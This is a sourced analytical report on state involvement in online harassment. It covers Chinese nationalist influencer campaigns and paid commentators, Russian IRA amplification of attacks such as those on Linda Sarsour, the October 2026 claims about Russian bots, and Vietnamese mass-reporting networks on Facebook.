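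WHYNOT's *"State-backed" Online Abuse*, which investigated two of the best-known campaigns, found a profit motive at every level, down to individual bloggers. Digua Xiong Laoliu, an influencer who spread sexual rumours about a target, used his account mainly to advertise and sell goods. Guancha put a link to its online shop at the end of an article accusing *The Economist* of malice. WHYNOT also found that Guancha's parent company had set up a firm to run a WeChat account called "Hu Xijin Observes", named after the then editor of *Global Times*. This shows a business relationship between state and private media, but it doesn't show that anyone instructed them to attack the same person.

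Financial and political explanations for influencers' attacks on the party's critics are largely compatible. The attacks are profitable partly because censors suppress the other side, so an influencer who defended those critics would have no audience to sell to.

Officials also reward influencers directly. In 2019 Guyan Muchan, who has 6.4 million Weibo followers, published the phone numbers and photographs of ordinary people who supported the Hong Kong protests and encouraged users to target them. In July 2021 the internet office of Guangdong province named her a "Network Civilization Propaganda Ambassador". At the least, harassing people did not disqualify her, just as it did not disqualify the bloggers whom Duterte appointed in the Philippines.

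### How victims guess who is behind an attack

Since they have no access to orders, victims look for clues in the timing of an attack, its language and its consequences.

Victims tend to suspect official involvement when an attack uses old posts and coincides with a diplomatic dispute, rather than immediately following something they posted. One interviewee saw the year's gap between Xu's report and the attack on her as a sign of such involvement. Victims also consider how long an attack lasts. Several interviewees said grassroots campaigns usually end within days and rarely last more than two weeks, while state-backed campaigns can go on for a month or longer.

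Official attackers tend to be polite and abstract. In March 2022 Xinhua accused Chinese reporters at Western outlets of being "pawns" without naming any of them. Grassroots attackers swear, name and often doxx their victims, and use sexual insults against women. *China Daily*'s article on Xu fell between the two styles, because its picture was insulting but its text only hinted.

Victims care most about the consequences of an attack. They associate grassroots attacks with little worse than a suspended account, but think a state-backed one could lead to interrogation, detention or a ban on leaving the country. One interviewee who worked abroad missed his grandfather's funeral because he was afraid to go back. Of the survey respondents, 53.8% feared that the authorities would cancel their parents' pensions.

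The length of an attack looks like a weaker sign of state involvement in the well-documented case of Tzu-i Chuang, a Taiwanese American food writer whose husband was the US consul general in Chengdu. In July 2020 China ordered the consulate to close, and the next day Guancha published an article attacking her over an old post in which she had compared her family's evacuation during the pandemic to the flight of Jews from the Nazis. Within hours the Communist Youth League and a state-owned news site had reposted the article, and later that day *Global Times* reported angry users' comments about her. Global Voices' *Chinese state media instrumental in smear campaign* (2021) describes Doublethink Lab research that found state media had been instrumental in the campaign. Fang's interviewees also saw the length of the attack as a sign of state involvement.

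A private website published the article that began the attacks on Chuang. The second wave, in early 2021, started when a nationalist influencer called Sima Nan claimed that she was a sex worker whom Taiwan had assigned to an American diplomat. Other influencers copied the story for traffic. Michael Berry, who translated the Wuhan diary of the novelist Fang Fang, was attacked in a similar way. WHYNOT's timeline of the attacks on him runs from April to late June 2020, and eight of its nine entries are posts by private accounts. An attack can evidently last for months because influencers keep profiting from it.

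The removal of victims' replies is more revealing. Berry gave an interview to a French broadcaster and posted it on Weibo, where it received more than 300,000 views before censors removed it two or three hours later. Chuang's lawyer wrote to Weibo, which did not answer, and to Tencent, which deleted a few examples of the abuse. Chuang said that posts defending her vanished, or the people who wrote them lost their accounts. Platforms in most countries ignore complaints about abuse, which brings them traffic, so inaction alone proves little. Commercial neglect is a much less convincing explanation when a platform removes the defence and leaves up the attack.

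### Three kinds of campaign

Fang sorts campaigns by how much state involvement the victims perceive. The table's last column matches each kind to Nyst and Monaco's scale, which runs from direction to endorsement.

| Kind | How it unfolds | Example from the interviews | Nearest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-initiated | Officials or state media begin, volunteers follow, and censors silence dissent; lasts longer | Authors of Bloomberg's COVID-19 resilience ranking, 2021 | Incited, or directed if there were orders |
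| State-endorsed | Volunteers begin, state media join in, and censors silence dissent; shorter | The film director Chloé Zhao, 2021 | Leveraged or endorsed |
| State-tolerated | Volunteers act alone, and censors leave the victim's defenders alone; shorter | Private citizens who criticised the government | Endorsed at most |

Fang says that state-initiated campaigns involve clear top-down directives, but the example of Bloomberg's ranking, which put the United States ahead of China, doesn't include one. The foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called the ranking "nothing but a laughingstock". State media then mocked its authors, and users called them traitors and sluts. Zhao gave a cue in public, but it is not known whether any instructions went with it.

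In Chloé Zhao's case, volunteers changed the official line. When she won a Golden Globe for *Nomadland*, state media called her "the pride of China". Nationalist users then found old interviews in which she had mildly criticised the country. State media turned against her, and the authorities ordered platforms to censor discussion of the film. The early praise suggests that officials were not directing the volunteers from the start.

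The typology shows how victims understand what happened to them, and Fang says it was not designed to establish how involved the state really was. The 13 interviewees were mostly young, female and highly educated, all lived in big cities, and more than half worked in media or culture. Fang found survey respondents by asking participants to recommend others, so the survey probably overrepresents people who knew one another and perhaps shared theories about who was attacking them. The 25 cases had all attracted wide attention, so they reveal less about quiet campaigns against unknown people. Some interviewees believed that everything in China eventually leads back to the state, and Fang accepts that this could make them exaggerate its role.

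### Strategic ambiguity

It is hard or impossible to tell which actions are the state's. Fang attributes this to *strategic ambiguity*, in which the state and its supporters work towards the same end without explicit coordination.

The state doesn't need to give orders because volunteers can work out what officials want. They learn from propaganda who the enemies are, and from unpunished attacks that it is safe to join in. Some do so from conviction or personal grievance, others for recognition or clicks. State media can repeat useful attacks, and officials can deny involvement in any that become embarrassing. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) describes the same arrangement for ordinary propaganda on Weibo, where government and media accounts build a story and celebrity accounts repost it.

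Volunteers offer any government deniability and authenticity. The Chinese state can also leave the obscenities to them, and can take up or drop a campaign as relations with other countries change. But it cannot always control them. In May 2021 an official account of the party's legal affairs commission posted a picture of a Chinese rocket launch beside one of an Indian cremation, with a joke about ignition. Hu Xijin, the *Global Times* editor who had helped to start the attack on Fang Fang, suggested that official accounts should show sympathy for India, and nationalists then attacked him as disloyal. The Communist Youth League later complained about influencers who had turned patriotism into a business.

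There is good evidence that the ambiguity exists, but less that it is strategic. Fang traces it to partly commercial media, disagreement between levels of the state, a secretive political system and propaganda that invites participation. Most of these would exist even if nobody had planned to confuse victims, and interviews with victims cannot show what officials intended. A more cautious reading is that officials benefit from the ambiguity and see no reason to clear it up, but did not design it.

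### What the paid commentators do

China also has people who post for the government while pretending to be ordinary citizens. Chinese users call them the "fifty-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. Before 2017, most journalists and scholars assumed their job was to argue with the government's critics.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analyzed emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. From 2,341 emails sent in 2013 and 2014, they extracted 43,757 posts that commentators had submitted as proof of work. More than 200 government agencies had produced 99.3% of the posts. The researchers found no sign of payment per post, so commenting was probably part of a government job.

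About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none taunted foreign countries or argued with anyone. The posts came in bursts, often when people might protest. For example, within hours of deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district produced hundreds of posts about economic development and the "China Dream". King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to distract people rather than persuade them.

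They then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found that 64% of the posts were cheerleading, while taunts and arguments made up about 4% each. To check that they had found real commentators, they sent the account holders a friendly message asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Among suspected commentators, 59% said yes, close to the 57% of known commentators from the leak and far above the 19% of ordinary users. Extrapolating from Zhanggong, they estimated that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year.

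If government employees mostly cheer for the regime, someone else must be doing the attacking. King and colleagues provide some support for this inference. They examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the fifty-cent party, and 65% of these posts taunted or argued. The few accused people they could identify, who included a nationalist blogger and a comedian, were very unlikely to be government commentators. King and colleagues also mention unpaid users, nicknamed "little red flowers", who attack the regime's opponents online.

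But the inference only holds for the kind of commentator King and colleagues studied. To find commentators beyond those in the leak, they searched for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had interacted with a county government's Weibo page. That method would miss staff who send threats by private message, post on foreign platforms or work for another part of the state. King and colleagues warn that the police and the Communist Youth League may fabricate posts too, with different content. In 2023 US prosecutors charged Chinese police officers with harassing dissidents abroad from fake accounts, and AI developers have since seen signs of covert Chinese "cyber special operations" against critics. One of Fang's interviewees, a journalist for a Western outlet, received a stream of abuse while covering a disaster in China. She believed the city's government was sponsoring it, and it stopped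 after her employer complained to the foreign ministry.

In 2013 and 2014, local propaganda offices left attacks to others, but the state probably paid some of those attackers. Nationalist volunteers also target people outside China, getting around the country's internet blocks to attack them on Twitter and Facebook.

### Doxxing and the law

Some nationalist attackers target people who have not criticized the government. In *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in mainland China who had experienced doxxing. One had commented on a basketball game between China and another country, and attackers called him a traitor before spreading his personal information. Others had offended a celebrity's fans or fallen out with a partner. Most of the doxxers seemed to be ordinary users, though some could get leaked or black-market data. One participant's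 former partner reportedly had contacts who could buy a person's entire profile, including details of relatives, for a few thousand yuan.

In Poland, an anonymous user had confidential files, which suggested official help. In China, having someone's identity number or home address is much weaker evidence that the state is behind an attack, because an angry stranger may be able to buy that information. The sample is small and young (12 of the 18 are students) and covers many private quarrels, so it can't show how often doxxers target people for their politics.

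The government says it wants to stop online violence. In 2023 judicial and police authorities issued guidelines with tougher penalties. Four agencies then issued rules, described in Xinhua's *China's cyber abuse regulation to take effect in August* (2024). Platforms that break them can be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about $27,600), according to Caixin Global's *China Rolls Out New Rules for Online Sites to Curb Cyberbullying* (2024). On 29 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft law that would raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan. The draft also covers AI-enabled abuse, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

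The draft law defines online violence to include concentrated insults, rumours, threats and the unlawful disclosure of personal information, which describes most of what happened to Xu. People who organise, incite or assist it could face heavier penalties, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026). As written, the draft would cover an influencer who publishes protesters' phone numbers. But regulators seem unlikely to apply it to patriotic influencers, given that a provincial internet office honoured one of them in 2021.

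The draft would also make people abroad liable for online violence against individuals or organisations in China. In 2021 a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that individuals and entities in Xinjiang might sue the BBC journalist John Sudworth over his "slanderous reports", and that this had "nothing to do with the government". If regulators treated persistent criticism of a Xinjiang factory as defamation, they could apply the law, which is aimed at mobs, to the people mobs attack.

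## Do governments amplify harassment that began in other countries?

The governments in the Ecuadorian, Polish and Chinese cases had supporters they could reward, supply with documents or rouse with a broadcast. A government joining a quarrel abroad usually has no such following there, but it can look for people who already dislike the target and make their posts more visible. Russia did this to Americans on Twitter from 2015 to 2018. Researchers could study the method closely because Twitter later published the tweets of accounts it traced to Russia. They have had much less success in finding out how much abuse those accounts added to what Americans were producing anyway.

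### How the IRA used other people's posts

Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Engaging with others*, studied how IRA staff interacted with accounts the IRA did not run, using the English-language tweets the staff posted between 2015 and 2017. Most earlier researchers had looked at what the Russian accounts wrote. Linvill and Warren counted replies and retweets and calculated each one's share of weekly output.

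Three types of IRA account did nearly all of this. "Right Trolls" posed as anti-immigrant Trump supporters, and "Left Trolls" posed as left-wing Americans, often Black activists. "Hashtag Gamers" joined Twitter word games in which users compete to write the best joke for a hashtag. The Right and Left Trolls went through three phases.

| Phase | When | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Mostly autumn 2015, and again in summer 2016 for a new batch of Right Trolls | Wrote their own posts and replied to prominent users in the communities they wanted to join |
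| Growth | Until about August 2016 | Split their output roughly evenly between their own posts and retweets of outsiders, while gaining followers |
| Amplification | From mid-September 2016 (Right Trolls) or early October (Left Trolls) until May 2017 | Posted far more than before, with over 90% of it retweets of outsiders |

The early replies were a way to get noticed. Few people see posts from a new account with no followers, but a reply to a well-known user appears beneath that user's tweet. Replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of an average Left or Right Troll's tweets to less than 5% over its first thousand tweets. The Right Trolls that appeared at the start of 2016 went through the same reply-heavy phase a few months later, which suggests that it depended on the accounts' age and had little to do with the news.

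During the growth phase, the average number of followers rose for every type. The median rose less, especially for Left Trolls, so a few very successful accounts probably produced much of the increase.

On 6 October 2016, the Right and Left Trolls both began tweeting much more often and almost exclusively retweeting outsiders. It was the Left Trolls' busiest day of the campaign. The next day, WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Linvill and Warren see some evidence that the IRA picked the date to stir up left-wing users who already distrusted Clinton, though their account of the method doesn't depend on this. The Hashtag Gamers never made this switch, and they tweeted less and less until they stopped in July 2017.

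Between October 2016 and May 2017, IRA accounts retweeted more than 100,000 different accounts outside the IRA. Linvill and Warren compared these with the accounts retweeted in a random sample of 200,000 retweets, drawn from 2 million ordinary tweets that mentioned Trump or Clinton in the first week of October 2016. The accounts the IRA retweeted had fewer followers, tweeted less and were less likely to be verified. Their profile descriptions resembled those of the trolls that retweeted them, although words such as "News", "Author" and "Radio" appeared more often.

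Two sets of accounts with opposite politics switched from writing their own posts to retweeting within about three weeks of each other, and both kept retweeting for seven months. This is strong evidence of a shared method, because unconnected users would be very unlikely to do the same. The staff had spent more than a year building American characters, but just before the election they used them mostly to repeat what real Americans were writing.

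Linvill and Warren think the IRA was probably trying, at least in part, to make like-minded Americans more prominent. Another possibility is that it was under orders to raise its output and retweeted a lot because retweeting is quick. The comparison with random accounts also has a weakness, because those users were passing on posts about Trump or Clinton a month before the election and were probably retweeting many famous people. The IRA also retweeted posts on other subjects, where the typical author may be less well known.

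The study doesn't show that amplification worked. Linvill and Warren followed the IRA accounts' follower numbers over time, but they looked up the outsiders only once, in January 2019. By then 13% of the outsiders that the IRA had retweeted were no longer on Twitter. To show an effect, they would have needed to know whether outsiders gained followers faster after an IRA retweet than similar accounts that the IRA ignored. Some of the 100,000 were retweeted repeatedly, but many may have gained only a retweet or two.

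They also did not separate abuse from other political talk. An IRA account that retweeted a stranger might have been sharing an insult, a news story or the time of a rally.

### Foreign accounts and feminists

Bradshaw and Henle (2021), in *The Gender Dimensions of Foreign Influence Operations*, looked at hostile content in tweets from accounts that Twitter had attributed to the IRA, Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU), Iran and Venezuela. From about 3.9 million tweets in English, they selected the 7,506 that contained any of eleven terms, such as #feminism, #WomensMarch and #FeminismIsCancer, and then read and sorted them by hand.

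Ten accounts produced more than a third of the 7,506 tweets that Bradshaw and Henle studied, all of which came from accounts linked to governments. Bradshaw and Henle write in their summary that the ten "drove more than one-third of the Twitter conversations about feminism and women's rights", which could be misread as a share of everything people on Twitter said about feminism. The IRA ran five of the ten accounts and the GRU four, and all nine spread hostile material. The ten accounts' share of the tweets may be overstated, because Twitter looks for automated activity when it searches for such networks and so tends to catch the busiest accounts.

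Feminism was also a small part of the operations. The 7,506 tweets were about 0.2% of the English-language total, although a hashtag search misses posts without hashtags.

More than 64% of the IRA's tweets in the sample were negative about feminism, and fewer than 20% were positive. Some of the negative tweets insulted women's looks. Others repeated feminists' own criticisms of their movement, for example that it was too white to represent Black women or too wealthy to represent poor ones. Russian accounts posted about 86% of the tweets that used these criticisms. Bradshaw and Henle argue that the aim was to stop women from seeing themselves as one group, which they would need to do to organise.

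Attacks on particular people made up about 8% of the sample, and almost half of these concerned Hillary Clinton. Such attacks made up 12% of the GRU's tweets and 6% of the IRA's. The IRA attacked Madonna more than any other celebrity. Fewer than 5% of the personal attacks were on ordinary users.

The accounts rarely tagged the women they attacked. Putting @ before a username on Twitter notifies that person, but a post with the name in plain text beside a popular hashtag is shown to people following the hashtag, and the target might never see it. Bradshaw and Henle say that the attacks reinforced a culture of hate but did not try to silence women with direct threats. They suggest that threats may be more useful at home, where a government can follow them with an arrest, or that the operators may have sent threats by private message, which the researchers couldn't see.

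If the first explanation is right, the foreign operators made and spread the material and left the abuse to people in the target's country. Bradshaw and Henle can't say how many people joined in, because Twitter's data do not distinguish retweets by real users from those by other state accounts. The claim that the attacks fed a hostile climate is therefore an inference from the content of the tweets.

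Iran took the opposite side. More than 20% of its tweets in the sample expressed solidarity with the Women's March or #MeToo, despite the Iranian government's treatment of women. Bradshaw and Henle think Iran supported these movements because both were critical of Trump.

### Linda Sarsour and the Women's March

Linda Sarsour, a Palestinian American activist from Brooklyn, was one of four co-chairs of the Women's March, which drew more than four million people across the United States on 21 January 2017. Ellen Barry of The New York Times reconstructed the Russian campaign against her in a 2022 article, which the Wisconsin Muslim Journal republished.

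Sarsour had opponents long before Russian accounts began posting about her. She supports the movement to boycott Israel, and pro-Israel politicians in New York had worried for some time about her growing influence on the left. Trump had also helped popularise a conspiracy theory that Muslims wanted to impose sharia law on the United States.

Russian accounts first targeted the march itself by joining #RenameMillionWomenMarch, a word game started by a right-wing podcaster from Indiana. From 19 January, 46 of these accounts contributed 459 entries, many of them crude. On the evening of the march, the IRA account @TEN_GOP, which posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans, tweeted that Sarsour favoured sharia law. The tweet was retweeted 8,046 times. An hour later @PrisonPlanet, an influential right-wing account, posted on the same theme, and the next day 1,157 right-wing accounts published 1,659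 posts about it.

On 23 January Sarsour woke to find herself trending on Twitter. Hate mail from all over the country began arriving at the Arab American association she ran, and she stepped down in February because she feared she had become a liability. Protesters later camped outside the restaurant where her brother worked and demanded that his employer fire him. He left the job and eventually moved away from New York.

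The clearest example of Russian accounts amplifying an American's attack came that spring, when a public health school invited Sarsour to speak at its graduation. GRU accounts circulated #CancelSarsour for more than a month beforehand. The far-right polemicist Milo Yiannopoulos then called her a "ticking time bomb" at a protest, and @TEN_GOP tweeted highlights of his remarks, getting 3,954 retweets. In July, after she described standing up to unjust government policies as "the best form of jihad", Russian accounts posted about her 184 times in one day.

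In all, 152 Russian accounts posted 2,642 tweets about Sarsour in about eighteen months, or roughly five a day. The 1,157 right-wing accounts posted more than 60% as many in a single day. Nobody has published a total for all tweets about her, so the Russian share can't be calculated, but it must have been small by number of posts. It was larger by reach. Three of @TEN_GOP's tweets about her were retweeted more than 18,000 times in total, though some of these retweets may have come from other Russian accounts.

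The hostility therefore came before the Russian campaign, but the flood of abuse did not. @TEN_GOP posted an hour before @PrisonPlanet, so it may have set off the surge about sharia. But a Muslim woman in a hijab had just helped lead one of the largest protests in American history against a new president, and several people could have thought of the same attack independently that evening. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the person who wrote the @PrisonPlanet post had seen the Russian one.

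Several critics thought Barry's article gave Russia too much credit. According to The National Interest's *Did Russian Trolls Really Fracture the Women’s March?*, many more of the attacks came from conservative media than from Russia, and Barry's article did not establish how much Russia had contributed to the march's divisions. *Left-wing anti-Semitism broke up the Women’s March, not Russia*, a JNS column, blames the leaders' own conduct. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, wrote in its *Letter to the New York Times Regarding Recent Article on Linda Sarsour* that Russian trolling should not distract from statements by Sarsour and other organisers that it considers antisemitic.

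The critics have the stronger case about the march. Disputes about identity and antisemitism had strained its organisers from the early days, and the coalition broke apart after one co-chair, Tamika Mallory, attended an event held by the Nation of Islam leader Louis Farrakhan in 2018 and refused to disavow him. Russian accounts posted about this ten or twenty times a day that spring, but Barry found no evidence that they were a main driver of the conversation. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation whom Barry interviewed, warned that exaggerating such operations makes them more powerful.

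This does little to weaken the narrower claim that Russia targeted Sarsour. Two Russian organisations spent a year and a half spreading falsehoods about her, including that she supported ISIS, and those claims were false whether or not her American critics had a point.

On 2 August 2017, the fake Tennessee Republican account @TEN_GOP and at least ten other IRA accounts also called for the dismissal of Trump's national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, according to *A View from the Digital Trenches* (Schafer 2018). Schafer calls this an inside attack because the accounts were posing as loyal Trump supporters. Their posts prove that the IRA took part, but are little evidence of how many real Trump supporters wanted McMaster gone.

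### The Last Jedi

In December 2017 Disney released *Star Wars: The Last Jedi*, and some fans objected loudly to its female and non-white characters. The actress Kelly Marie Tran left social media because of the abuse that followed, Fortune (2018) reported. In 2018 the researcher Morten Bay published *Weaponizing the Haters* in the journal First Monday, and many news outlets took it as proof that Russia was behind the anger.

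Bay examined 967 accounts that tweeted at the film's director, Rian Johnson, in the seven months after its release. Of these, 206 were negative about the film, and he judged that 101 of those simply disliked it. The other 105 were 11 bots, 33 apparent trolls or sock puppets (fake accounts run by people), and 61 accounts that seemed to be pushing a political agenda. He wrote that more than half of the critics were bots, trolls or political activists, and that some of them appeared to be Russian trolls.

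The largest group in that "more than half" was political activists. Even if every one of the 44 bots and trolls had been Russian, which Bay did not claim, they would have made up about 21% of the critics and less than 5% of the accounts he studied. MarketWatch's headline nevertheless announced that Russian trolls had stoked the fans' outrage. Bay then explained that Russian bots had generated no notable activity around the film, according to The Washington Post's *So Did Russian Bots Try to Bring Down Star Wars?*

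Bay's figures also don't cover what happened to Tran, because he collected tweets addressed to Johnson. His count of accounts over seven months can't establish who started the quarrel either.

The Stranger's *How Russian Trolls Used Star Wars Fandom to Speed Us Towards Dystopia* (2018) complains that within a week men were using the study to excuse their own abuse. By misreading the study, journalists had accidentally given harassers some protection, because a man who has abused an actress can point to a headline that blames Russia.

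### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent target is Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, who wants her country to join the European Union. Several Russia-linked operations attacked her and her party at once before the parliamentary elections of September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*. The Foundation to Battle Injustice published bogus investigations to discredit her. A network that Recorded Future calls Operation Undercut devoted much of its effort to attacking her, including on TikTok for the first time. Pravda Moldova, a pro-Russian news aggregator, concentrated on Moldovan politics.

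Recorded Future also describes covert Facebook pages connected with Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch, and a television channel linked to him, so the Russia-linked operations were working against Sandu alongside a Moldovan's network. This looks more like several organisations targeting one politician than a state joining in harassment by ordinary people. Recorded Future has attributed the operations more firmly than anyone has for the other recent cases, but it is less clear than in Sarsour's case that Russia was making real people's abuse more visible.

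The evidence of state involvement is weaker in the case of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that inauthentic accounts portrayed her as a puppet of the United States in 2026. The company counts an account as inauthentic if it shares pro-China or pro-Russia content, claims no connection with either government, and is automated or misrepresents itself. A Chinese nationalist who attacked Takaichi under a false identity could meet that definition without state help.

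Researchers from the Network Contagion Research Institute argue in City Journal (2025) that hostile foreign states use bots to promote "fake MAGA" influencers, who pose as Trump supporters while spreading those states' messages. After a gunman killed two Israeli embassy workers in Washington in May 2025, for example, prominent far-right accounts claimed that Israel had staged the murders. The researchers analysed more than 1,000 accounts that had taken part in such "false flag" talk and judged nearly a quarter of them inauthentic.

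This is evidence of fake accounts, but the link to foreign governments rests largely on the fact that the messages suit those governments. Influencers can buy fake engagement to increase their income, and spammers attach themselves to anything popular. The researchers accept that the influencers may not knowingly coordinate with the bots. The evidence in the IRA case is far stronger because Twitter had traced specific accounts to the organisation, and former employees and American prosecutors have described how it worked.

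### Did Russian bots go quiet in October 2026?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a major Russian technology company. Within a day of the third strike, people on X were claiming that accounts run from Russia had fallen silent in communities that support Germany's far-right AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in total. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted the idea, and many people said that social media suddenly felt more pleasant.

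If it had been true, researchers would have had a rare natural experiment. They could have compared Western political arguments with and without the Russian accounts to see how much those accounts had contributed.

The chart that most people cited came from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak on 11 October, but most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search engine crawler, which indexes web pages, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, traces the mistake to the word "bot". Cloudflare uses it for any program that visits websites automatically, whereas a social bot is an account that imitates a person. Cloudflare has hardly any way of counting social bots.

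Graphika, which maps online communities and had counted the right-wing posts about Sarsour for The New York Times, compared the claims with its own data. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 posts that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. In the previous eleven weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims, including the MAGA and Reform UK ones, lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

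Graphika also looked into a chart posted by Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart listed no platform or source, but the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim the next day.

Graphika's test cannot show that few AfD or MAGA supporters online are Russian accounts. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that the monitoring company LetsData found known Russia-linked networks keeping to their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes. One of them had previously spread fake versions of the German newspaper *Die Welt* and was now promoting a fake Ukrainian news site. If the strikes never took the Russian accounts offline, Western communities would have stayed just as busy however many such accounts they contained.

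The episode does show how readily people believe that foreigners are behind abuse they dislike. Heer (2026) argues in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* that this belief makes it harder to confront the platforms that reward hostility and the users who supply it, many of whom live in the same country as their targets. Sarsour's experience fits this, since most of her attackers were probably American, as she had assumed.

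Outside researchers would now struggle to repeat Linvill and Warren's work. In 2018 Twitter preserved 10 million IRA tweets for anyone to study, but DiResta says platforms have since reduced access to their data. The European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to let researchers obtain such data from large platforms, though Holnburger reports that applications often take a long time and that platforms frequently reject them.

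## How are platforms' complaint systems turned against critics?

Mass reporting succeeds if a moderator or an automated system accepts just one of the false complaints. It doesn't need to reach other users, unlike the posts from Russian accounts that amplified attacks on Linda Sarsour.

Filing complaints against critics suits a government that works through volunteers, because it almost eliminates two of the six tasks in an attack, making material and spreading it. A volunteer doesn't have to write well or attract followers, and filing a complaint takes less nerve than threatening a stranger. Platforms don't normally tell users who complained about them. Volunteers can also complain from their own accounts, which saves the work of creating fake ones. China's *jubao* channels can send a complaint straight to the regulator, but in the cases below the attackers had to get an American company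 to punish the target.

A thousand false complaints may work better than one because each gives the platform another chance to make a mistake. If a platform reviewed every complaint separately and wrongly upheld one in 200, a thousand complaints would have a more than 99% chance of causing at least one wrongful removal. If it merged them into a single review, the chance would be one in 200. These figures are only an illustration, since platforms don't publish their error rates for such complaints.

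### Force 47 and its volunteers

Facebook has 60 to 70 million users in Vietnam and is the country's main platform for political dissent. The government has not built a Chinese-style firewall, so it has tried to control what people post on Facebook. By 2014, Facebook had suspended activists' pages for "abuse". Angelina Trang Huynh, one of those who lost access, blamed "opinion shapers", the Communist Party's online supporters. Global Voices (2014) reproduced instructions from a Facebook page for admirers of the security police, which explained how to report the page of Viet Tan, an outlawed pro-democracy party.

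Force 47 takes its name from Directive 47, which the army's political department issued in January 2016. According to a Reuters investigation in the Cyprus Mail (2021), its soldiers run pro-government Facebook groups and correct "wrong views" alongside their normal duties. The general in charge said in 2017 that it had 10,000 members. A researcher told Reuters that the soldiers were better trained in party ideology than the opinion shapers and cost less because they did not ask for an allowance.

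On the day state media announced Force 47, somebody created a private Facebook group called E47. The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam’s Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity’s Plea* (2020) describes how it worked, based on a reporter's access to the group. A member would post a link to a critic's page, often with a red X over the critic's picture, and others would file false complaints and post screenshots as proof. The group had more than 3,400 members, and two of its administrators were editors at Vietnamese news outlets. Some of the most active members appeared to be police officers and soldiers, who used personal accounts with photographs of themselves in uniform.

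The Intercept could not establish whether E47 was an official operation, but police did act on what its members found. When a man in Hanoi mocked a policeman on Facebook, a member of E47 sent the post to an officer. Police detained the man and made him sign a printed copy of the post, and photographs of this then appeared in the group. The link is weaker for Nguyen Quoc Duc Vuong, an activist. In June 2018 a member shared his profile, hoping police would investigate, and a man who said he was a police officer in Vuong's province offered to help. Police arrested Vuong more than a year later, and a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. But he had also taken part in a large protest, so police could have found him without E47.

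Mai Khoi, a Vietnamese singer and activist, spent two years asking Facebook to remove E47. In December 2019 Alex Warofka, a Facebook manager, told her that the group did not count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because that rule required fake accounts and many members used their real names. He also said Facebook had not found enough other violations to remove the group. Mai Khoi asked why Facebook had no policy against coordinated *authentic* behaviour, and she says he had no answer.

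Facebook began to develop a rule against mass reporting in early 2021, according to *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022). The rule covers networks that work together to get accounts or content wrongly removed, whether or not they use fake accounts. That July, after Reuters asked about E47, the company removed it for "coordinating attempts to mass report content". Many of the other Force 47 groups that Reuters had identified stayed up, because their members used real names and were not breaking any rules.

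### What Meta said about the December 2021 network

On 1 December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed another Vietnamese network for mass reporting. According to Gleicher, in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, its members falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. They used mostly authentic and duplicate accounts to file hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Some operators also ran fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as impostors.

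Meta's David Agranovich told Reuters that this network was separate from E47. He also said that some of the accounts openly advertised the removal of other people's accounts as a commercial service, as Pearson (2021) reported in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. These sellers may not have cared about politics, and their customers could have been officials, private nationalists or people with personal grudges.

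Vietnam's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters, but the army's newspaper published an altered version of Agranovich's statement. According to Radio Free Asia (2021), the paper quoted him as saying that the removed accounts had targeted activists *and the government*, and had opposed its policies. This made it appear that Meta had acted against the state's opponents.

Meta did not say who ran the Vietnamese network, how many accounts it had or how many of its complaints succeeded. In the same announcement, it linked one other network to Hamas and another to the Belarusian KGB. Meta may have had no evidence of a state link in Vietnam, or not enough to publish. It also had a business reason to be careful, since Vietnam had severely slowed Facebook's local servers in 2020 until the company agreed to censor more political content. Meta has published nothing that helps decide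 between these explanations.

Meta may have concluded much more in private than it said in public. Viet Tan's *Harmful network targets Vietnamese civil society* (2022) refers to internal Facebook documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, and says the company had "med/high confidence" that Vietnamese government and military entities had commissioned and directed mass reporting and brigading. But Viet Tan is one of the network's likely targets, its summary of the documents is second-hand, and they may concern networks other than the one Meta removed that December.

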